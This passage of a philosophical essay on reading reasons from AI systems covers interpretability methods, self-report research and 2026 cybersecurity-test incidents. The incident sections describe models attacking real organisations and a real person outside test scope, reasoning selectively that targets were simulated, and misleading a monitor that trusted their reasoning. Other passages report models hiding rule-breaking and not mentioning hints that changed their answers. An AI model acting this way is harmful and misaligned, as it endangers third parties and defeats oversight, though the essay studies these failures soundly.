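People change with context too, and we manage to interpret them. An actor who shouts "Fire!" in a play doesn't believe there is a fire, and we can tell because he stays on the stage. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in a similar way, by varying the prompt and seeing how their actions change. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, for example, that suggests that the whining is a habit. Herbert may not have to decide whether his model is playing a part, because he can interpret the part itself if the model treats applicants consistently whenever it screens them.

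Zerilli assumes that automated decision tools have no hidden motives, but the research on deception also means that this assumption is no longer safe for language models. It still looks reasonable for the systems Zerilli was writing about, which learn from labelled examples to make predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which language models showed early signs of being able to scheme, which means deceiving people to get around safety tests and controls. They also cite a study in which training failed to eliminate scheming. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an Anthropic model tried to hide its rule-breaking.

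The loan model shows a different weakness in Zerilli's assumption. The assumption would be true of the model if it had no motive to deceive anyone, but its summaries would still mislead an interpreter who relied on them, because they concealed the real basis of its decisions.

### Belief or disregard in the 2026 security tests

In 2026, Anthropic had to interpret its own models after they attacked real organisations. The company had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills by asking them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

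Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave a largely charitable interpretation. It held that the models had mostly believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, so the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In Lewis's terms, the models had made a mistake that we might have made with the same instructions.

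By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. When the company showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. This shows that the context affected how the model interpreted the evidence, but not that the model was insincere, because someone who has been told that everything is simulated may reasonably discount signs that it isn't.

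Anthropic replayed the incident by restarting the model from points in the record with some of the evidence changed. When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, adding evidence that its target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. If it had been relying on the belief that its target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

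Stronger evidence did change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating unmistakably that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated alternative.

A charitable interpreter can make sense of this pattern with decision theory. Suppose completing the task earns 1 point and harming a real organisation loses c points. If the model assigns probability p to the target being real, going ahead has an expected value of 1 − cp, while stopping is worth 0. An agent that goes ahead when p is 50% but stops when p is 100% must have a c between 1 and 2. Such an agent would be rational, but it would care less than twice as much about harming strangers as about finishing an exercise, which fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness.

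The model's behaviour in another replay is harder to explain by any stable beliefs and values. Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came afterwards, even though the reminder was just as relevant. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing.

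Claude Opus 4.7, an older model involved in another of the incidents, is easier to interpret. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the record, it said in 89% of its answers that the company it was attacking was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the company's system. In replays, further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the system (from 69% to 67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

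Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission seems to have been one of its motivating reasons, because undermining the belief changed what it did. The belief was still careless. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 during tests in which it had deliberately allowed the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. The most serious involved an attack aimed at real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

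Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run for UK AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually said, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when allowed to continue, it attacked in every replay even with all 16. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that this would cause harm.

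An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition influenced the model much more than evidence about who would be harmed did. On the functional account of reasons, the prohibition was a strong reason not to attack, and the fact that the target was a real person was a very weak one.

The mistakes in the model's reasoning also all went in one direction. Järviniemi and colleagues found many invalid arguments that the target was simulated and no clearly invalid ones that it was real. For example, the model often inferred that its target was an AI agent because the target's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Honest mistakes would probably be more evenly spread, unless the model started with good reason to expect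 a simulation.

One weakness of all the replays is that they really were simulations, so a model that says nobody will get hurt is right. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The replayed records also contained some of the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more.

Even so, it is hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked real systems mainly because it believed they were simulated. It is also unclear whether it secretly knew they were real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, or that it had any goal beyond its task. But the model contradicted itself under questioning. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

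Monitors that take a model's stated beliefs at face value can also fail to catch such behaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

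## Reading reasons from a network's internal processing

Anthropic's replays left it unclear whether Mythos 5 secretly knew that its targets were real. But the company has all of the model's weights and activations and could look for the answer there. If researchers could read beliefs and aims directly from a network's activity, they would have less need to build simplified models of it or to assume that it is rational.

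### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes towards a proposition, such as the belief or desire that April will soon leave. Ideally, a "thought logging" system would take the facts about a network's computations and environment, and list the network's most important attitudes as they changed. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that moving the queen to f8 would probably win, then the goal of making that move.

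Chalmers also imagines "reason logging", which would link one attitude to another whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. This is close to what Herbert wants. A log for the hiring system might link "April has had three employers in four years" to "April will soon leave", and link that prediction to her low rank.

Logging which concepts are active wouldn't be enough. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The system's attitude matters too, because believing that lenders often deny loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal.

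The task resembles Lewis's problem of working out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him, but it starts from computational facts instead. To solve it, researchers have to know what a pattern of activity represents. Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophical theories of representation. According to the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those during training. According to the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. For example, hidden unit B in the toy network is active only when an applicant has had more than one employer for every two years of experience, and its activity lowers the score.

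Many philosophers now appeal to both principles, information and use. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

Information can also replace some charity. For example, it can help rule out sabotage, the interpretation on which the hiring system rejects April because it expects her to be excellent. Suppose researchers find an internal state that was high for past employees who did well and low for those who did badly, and that this state is low for April. By the information principle, the system represents her as someone who would do badly, which counts against sabotage.

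But an anti-rational interpretation would still fit, since the system could want bad employees, correctly expect April to be one, and reject her anyway. To exclude this interpretation, we have to assume the system tends to do what it believes will achieve its goals. Chalmers makes this assumption, and thinks it is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. So we would need charity even with complete access to a network.

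### What present methods can find

Chalmers thinks nobody has broad and reliable techniques for thought logging yet, and he expects the programme to take decades. Each existing method provides part of what a log would need.

One of these, causal tracing, is used to find where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Part of a middle layer was especially important. By editing such a layer, researchers can get a model to produce text that puts the tower in Rome, and even text that recommends flying there to see it. But when the text begins "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't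 complete it with "The Eiffel Tower". This makes it doubtful that the researchers had found and changed a belief.

Another method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations which pieces were where. Because correlations are easy to find, a probe may find information that the network never uses. To test for this, one can change the activations so that the probe's output changes from "black piece on e4" to "white piece on e4". The network then makes moves that suit a white piece there, which is good evidence that it uses the information.

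However, training a probe requires many examples for which researchers already know the right answer. They can check where the pieces are on a board, but they would struggle to collect examples in which Mythos 5 definitely believed that its target was real. Each probe also detects only what researchers chose in advance. Feng and colleagues partly overcame this limit by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe that detects which name goes with which country. Together these can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only ones of this form.

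Sparse autoencoders are networks that translate a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, without needing a list of concepts in advance. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but these interpretations came from Claude itself.

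But these units mostly correspond to concepts, and a log has to include propositions and attitudes as well. It can even be doubtful whether an active unit means the model is thinking about the concept. A unit for sycophancy was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

None of these methods obviously extends from belief-like states to goals. Chalmers also considers the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This reasoning can mention goals and probabilities in plain language, but he notes that it often misrepresents what happened inside the model.

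Chalmers would avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds by counting "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. This makes the programme easier to defend. But Graff thinks that having reasons requires treating something as counting for or against an action, and a log of generalized attitudes wouldn't show that a system does this.

### A neuron as a reason

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each neuron as a reason for belief, which can support some propositions and count against others. The method builds on a mathematical theory by Leitgeb, in which reasons have strengths and combine by addition, much as physical forces do. It works like this:

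1. Choose a set of sample situations, such as images together with their correct labels.
2. Run the network on each one and record the neuron's activation. The list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*, r.
3. Give each situation w a starting probability b(w). Usually all the situations are equally likely.
4. Treat a proposition A as the set of situations in which it is true.
5. Use the activations to update the probability of A:

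new probability of A = (sum of b(w) × exp(r(w)) over the situations in A) ÷ (the same sum over all the situations).

6. Calculate how strongly the neuron "speaks for" A:

strength = ½ × ln(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A),

where the odds of A are its probability divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and a neuron has an activation of 1 in the first two and −1 in the others.

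| Situation | Starting probability | Activation | Probability × exp(activation) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.092 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.092 | 0.06 |

Let A be the proposition that is true in the first two situations. Its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, so its odds rise from 1 to about 7.39, which is e². Half the natural logarithm of e² is 1, so the neuron supports A with strength 1 and the negation of A with strength −1. A proposition that is true in situations 1 and 3 still has a probability of 0.5, so the neuron is neutral about it.

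One interprets a group of neurons by adding their vectors. Two neurons with the vector above have a combined vector of (2, 2, −2, −2), which supports A with strength 2 and raises the probability of A to about 0.98.

The method also applies to hidden unit B. Suppose there are four equally likely applicants, one for each combination of four or nine years of experience and one or three employers. B has an activation of 2 for the applicant with four years and three employers, and zero for the others. It supports "four years and three employers" with strength 1, and "four years" and "three employers" separately with strength 0.72 each. The method can therefore describe polysemantic neurons, since a single neuron can support several propositions to different degrees.

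### Tests on digits and film reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. Their version was more than 99% accurate. They used 1,024 labelled images as the sample situations. Neurons in the early layers counted only weakly for or against particular digits, while those in later layers did so more strongly.

They then tested whether the strengths predicted the effect of changing the neurons. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m was the neuron's average activation. For example, a neuron with an average of 1 and an activation of −2 would get a new activation of 7. For every digit except 1, this always moved the network's answer away from the digit.

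That test is fairly easy to pass, because any of nine wrong answers counted as a success, and a large change to 20 neurons might disrupt the network whatever they represented. In a harder test, the researchers tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a particular digit. They changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit, this time to m − 5a. This worked about 60% of the time for all digits except 3, 4 and 9. A random switch to another digit would have produced the chosen one only about 11% of the time, so the strengths carried some information about what the neurons did.

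Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a copy of the network to have stronger reasons, by rewarding it when each output neuron counted in favour of its own digit. They report that steering then succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time for every digit. The new network also made fewer mistakes when they added noise designed to cause errors. Its accuracy fell to 78.6%, compared with 69.9% for a network with ordinary training. With stronger noise, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

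They applied the same method to a small language model that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Changing ten numbers in the model's last layer turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones 97.9% of the time, and the reverse change worked 98.6% of the time. This shows that the method also works on text, but the last layer is so close to the output that changing it reveals little about how the model reached its judgement.

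### Whether "speaks for" means more than correlation

The strength measures only how a neuron's activity varies with the situations in the sample. If we changed B's outgoing weight from −3 to 0, B would no longer affect anyone's score, but its reasons vector would stay the same. And if the only sample applicant with a short career and three employers were also the only one from a certain postcode, B would speak for "lives in that postcode" with strength 1, even though the toy network has no information about postcodes.

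The strength also doesn't measure how much the network relies on a neuron. If we multiplied B's incoming weights by 10 and divided its outgoing weight by 10, B's strength for "four years and three employers" would rise from 1 to 10, but no applicant's score would change.

Talk of updating beliefs can also mislead, because the starting probabilities come from the researchers, not the network. The rise from 0.5 to 0.88 is how much a rational agent with those starting probabilities would change its mind if it treated the activations as evidence, rather than a change in anything the network believes.

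The tests that change neurons show that the neurons affect the answer, which the strengths alone do not show. A neuron that carries information about an input and changes the output in the expected direction plays much of the role that the functional account requires of a motivating reason.

But these tests don't determine how to describe the information. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks, activity in a neuron that responded to the left and right markers might be strong evidence for "this patient has COVID-19", and changing it might change the diagnosis. The network's reason would still be the marker, but someone would discover this only if they thought to test a proposition about markers.

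It is also hard to infer a neuron's normal role from what happens when researchers change it. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different changes to a language model's internal states have the same effect on its behaviour. In experiments, changes at right angles to the intended direction steered the models almost as well. If the same is true of image classifiers, a successful intervention shows that certain neurons *can* push the answer towards a 3, but not that the network normally uses them to recognise a 3. According to the paper, further assumptions, such as that the result should hold in several environments, can narrow down the possibilities.

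### Tracing a replacement model

A reasons vector describes one neuron or group at a time, without showing how one step leads to the next. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers try to trace these steps in a language model, but they first replace the parts that are hard to read. The procedure has four main steps:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that mainly transform information. Only a few of its units, or "features", are active at once, and many of them respond to something people can name.
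2. They put the transcoder in place of those parts. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. To explain the model's response to a particular text, they adjust the replacement model to fit that text. They keep the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, exactly as they were in the original. They also add a correction wherever the transcoder made an error.
4. They draw an *attribution graph*, with arrows that show how strongly the words and features affected other features and the output. They then remove the parts that contributed least.

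In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths in the graph start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, then through a feature for outputting "DAG".

This explanation is much more detailed than LIME could give, because it includes intermediate steps and uses the model's weights as well as its outputs. But it depends on a separate replacement model that differs from the original, which makes it an idealisation in Norton's sense. On a test that left out the easiest cases, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original only 50% of the time.

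The corrections in step 3 guarantee that the adjusted version gives the same output as the original for the text in question, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. For example, the simpler scoring system without hidden units gives someone with nine years of experience and three employers 9 points too many. Subtracting a correction of 9 makes the score exactly right, but the system still greatly overstates how many points this applicant would lose for having a fourth employer.

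Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem and compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but can depart from it further away. To check a graph, they strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree, with some deviations. The graph also includes the corrections, so a reader can see how much of the computation the features miss, which LIME's coefficients don't show. However, no arrows lead into the corrections, so the reader can't tell where the missing part came from.

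Keeping the attention patterns fixed could be a particular problem for reason explanations. In the acronym example, the word "National" has very little effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, an effect the graph can't explain. Similarly, a language model might stop attending to April's Yale degree once it reads about the bribe. A graph might then show that the degree had little effect on the model's recommendation, but not that this was because of the bribe. It would miss the disabler, as a linear model does.

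The final pruning is also an idealisation. It typically removes about 90% of the features and other items in the graph, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. This is too much by Strevens's standard, because the discarded parts together make a difference. Potochnik could accept the loss if the pruned graph made an important pattern easier to see. Pruning is hard to avoid because even a short text can produce a graph with millions of arrows.

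Other researchers have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents a library for making and testing them on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. They compare the work to biology because AI models, like organisms, have complex mechanisms that nobody programmed.

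### Whether there is one correct breakdown

When researchers divide a network into features, the results depend on choices such as how many features to allow. If they allow more, a feature that responds to frequent job changes might split into one for short contracts and one for resignations. Researchers often take this "feature splitting" as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features.

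Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true set of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without assuming that only one of these levels is real. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. How well it does so may depend on what researchers want to do.

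This seems right about levels of detail. Herbert could learn something useful from either the single feature or the two narrower ones. But it doesn't mean all explanations are equally good. If one implies that changing April's postcode would raise her score and another implies that it wouldn't, at least one is wrong, whatever Herbert wants to know.

Williams and colleagues use such cases to argue that research on networks' internal processing needs philosophy. In one of their examples, on lie detection, researchers trained probes that could often classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and some of these researchers claimed to have found the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes did badly on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide appropriate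 behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built better data sets and used interventions to test whether such states affected a model's outputs.

In this case, a philosophical point about belief led to a better experiment. The point may not have had to come from philosophers, since computer scientists have also criticised probes for detecting information that a network doesn't use. Williams and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that scientists can do some of the philosophy themselves, but would often repeat work philosophers have already done.

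Philosophy may be harder to avoid when researchers have to decide what to do about a mechanism they have found. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that conceal information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, a second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get urgent care. All three might look like deception in the model's internal processing, but developers should probably remove only the one that deceives regulators. That judgement depends on normative reasons, which aren't found in the network.

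In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They study the narrower problem of how to tell whether two models have the same interpretation.

### Why circuits are hard to find

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. In the toy network, unit B is enough to explain why April's score is below zero. Without unit A, her score would still be negative, at −6 instead of −1. This circuit doesn't work for every applicant. Someone with five years of experience and three employers scores 4 in the full network, but B alone would give them −3.

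Checking every possible circuit is easy in a network with two hidden units, but a network with 100 has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and real networks have far more units. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output for even one input is NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. They also proved that efficient methods can't reliably get close to the smallest circuit, and that the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

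These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Their proofs are about multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, but transformers contain them, so the results also matter for language models.

One can efficiently find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another, which is enough to identify candidates for a concept. One can also efficiently find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron needed to do so, but may also contain neurons that contribute nothing. For April's negative score, A and B together form such a circuit, because removing B would raise her score to 5. A isn't needed, but someone who read reasons from this circuit might wrongly conclude that it had helped to make her score negative.

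Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular method, which removes components one at a time when their removal makes little difference, succeeds mainly at finding quasi-minimal circuits. Researchers are still looking for faster approximate methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. A faster search doesn't guarantee that the circuit it finds is the smallest or the only one.

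*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes recent work showing that several circuits in the same network can produce the same outputs. For someone who wants the system's reasons, this can be a more serious problem than a few superfluous neurons. Suppose one circuit in the hiring system marks April down for changing jobs and another marks her down for her postcode, and either is enough to put her last. A search for the smallest circuit might find only the job-change circuit. If researchers then switched off the postcode circuit to check for discrimination, April would still come last, and they might conclude that her postcode hadn't counted against her. They would discover the problem only if they also switched off the job-change circuit and saw that she came last with the postcode circuit on but not with it off.

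## Reasons that people and language models give for themselves

If Herbert rejects an applicant himself and says it was because of her short work history, nobody examines his brain to find the mechanism behind the decision. She might dispute whether a short history matters, but she would normally accept that this was his reason. Some philosophers think we should accept equally rough reasons from machines.

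### The parity argument

Zerilli bases this parity argument on the idea that the norms of a job should still apply when a system takes it over from a person, especially if the system's decisions affect people's rights or interests. We let judges, parole officers and managers explain their decisions by citing a few beliefs and aims, so the same kind of explanation should be enough from a system in the same role. Zerilli adds that brains and large networks are opaque in the same way, so it makes little sense to demand radically different explanations from them. He presents parity as a presumption that special features of a system could outweigh.

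Zerilli also derives a standard of accuracy from it. An explanation of a system should predict the system's decisions at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. He concedes that measuring how well people's reasons do this may be impossible. But he sees no basis for expecting the reasons of simple prediction tools to do worse, since these tools have no deceptive motives and are unlikely to be more complex than brains.

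Holding people and machines to the same standard doesn't by itself determine how high that standard should be. If people's explanations are poor, we could accept poor ones from machines or ask more of people. For example, Herbert's company could make him score each CV against fixed criteria before he ranks anyone. We may also tolerate people's explanations only because we can't get better ones. Nobody can make Herbert forget April and then judge her again with one fewer employer on her CV, but anyone with access to the hiring system can run that test in seconds. So the same norm, that stated reasons should be the real ones, could justify stricter checks on the system than on Herbert.

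### What people can report about their own minds

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Their review contains the best-known evidence that people explain themselves badly.

Valins and Ray ran an experiment with people who were afraid of snakes. The participants saw pictures of snakes and slides of the word "SHOCK", which came before an electric shock. Meanwhile they heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which sped up for the word but not for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were just noise. The participants seem to have concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much, but when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers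 showed no sign of this.

Bem and McConnell had people write essays arguing against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice about writing shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same view then, although they had given different answers at the time.

People still answer readily when asked why they did something. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer by consulting general theories about what causes what. If the real cause is a plausible one, the answer will be right, but only because the theory happens to fit. A short work history is a plausible reason for rejecting someone, so Herbert might cite it whether or not it influenced him.

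Other psychologists disputed this. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other evidence.

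### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson and colleagues later tested people's explanations more directly, in the first study of "choice blindness". Participants looked at two photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

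*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from those they gave for real ones on measures such as certainty and specificity. Listeners may therefore be unable to tell when someone is making up a reason. This doesn't show that people also make up their reasons for real choices, since a true explanation and an invented one can sound alike.

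*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) questions whether people miss the swaps. The researchers ran two computer experiments with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, they swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they mentioned the swap, and participants failed to report some swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to say so.

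If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the first study suggested, though a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed anything. This is only partly reassuring, because it would also mean that some participants gave reasons for a choice they knew they hadn't made.

### Keeping to a stated reason

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters accepts that people sometimes misreport the causes of their decisions, but thinks the parity argument overlooks what they do afterwards. People who state a reason commit themselves to acting in line with it (as Brandom also holds), and others may criticise them if they don't. They therefore tend to follow the reason they gave, which makes it a better description of how they decide from then on. Philosophers call this process "mindshaping".

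Suppose Herbert rejects an applicant mainly because he is tired, but says it was because of her short work history. If he shortlists someone with an equally short history the next day, a colleague may ask why. To stay consistent, he starts to count short histories against people. The false reason he gave for the first decision thus becomes a real reason for later ones.

Methods like LIME don't have this effect, because they describe a system without changing it. In Peters's example, a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the data. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a person who cited age would tend to start relying on it. Peters adds that forcing the system to follow its simple explanation would usually defeat the purpose of using a complex system.

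Some follow-up studies of choice blindness support him. When participants chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for, even though they had first rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own answers to political questions. Many accepted and defended the false answers, and the resulting change in attitude could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also describe preferences shifting towards the swapped option within seconds.

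Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) found much less adoption of false reports in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the original ones, participants gave the false rating in only 3% of trials. Asking for the original ratings tested memory more than commitment, but the result shows that people can go along with a false report without adopting it.

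Peters also argues that people usually keep to their stated reasons, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. The lack of accusations is weak evidence in hiring, where hardly anyone sees enough of a manager's rejections to notice a pattern.

Even if Peters is right, self-regulation comes too late to help April, since he acknowledges that a commitment can't change the past. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and blamed her short work history, he might treat later applicants with short histories more consistently, but he would still have discriminated against her and misled her about it. Herbert might also keep applying a bad reason just because he once gave it.

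Peters's second argument does concern the original decision. A doctor's intuitions may be opaque now, but they come from years of explicit teaching and criticism, so a diagnosis can rest on good reasons that the doctor has forgotten. Peters concedes that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way.

### Commitments in language models

Peters compares people with pairs of systems in which one decides and the other explains. A language model can do both, and whatever it writes becomes part of its input. If it writes to Herbert that April's three employers in four years count against her, it can use that sentence when it assesses the next applicant in the same conversation.

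*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence that models follow their own written reasoning within a single answer. It tested whether three models would stick to a source text. When a model explicitly argued in its reasoning for sticking to the source, it almost always did. But a model's reasoning can also lead it away from the task. In 65.1% of its responses, Claude called the source misinformation in its reasoning and then departed from it in its answer.

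A commitment that a model makes in one conversation normally has no effect on the next. Herbert's company could paste the model's stated policy into every conversation, or train the model to keep to it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model to describe its behaviour accurately from training it to behave as it says it does.

Suppose a model says it ignores career breaks but marks people down for them. The first kind of training would teach it to admit the penalty, and the second to stop applying it. The second closely resembles the self-regulation that Peters describes, with developers in the role of critics. This reduces the contrast between people and machines, especially as Peters thinks people also learn to act on the reasons they give through upbringing and social pressure.

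Pres and colleagues propose a research programme and mention several risks. A model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful, and in one study consistency training made models more sycophantic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

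### Hints that models don't mention

A model could follow its stated reasons in future even if those reasons did not produce its present answer. To test whether they did, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

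Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for using hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 still mentioned hints more often than models not trained to reason at length. For one kind of cue in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the rates were 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

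Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models mentioned influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned hints better than its size did.

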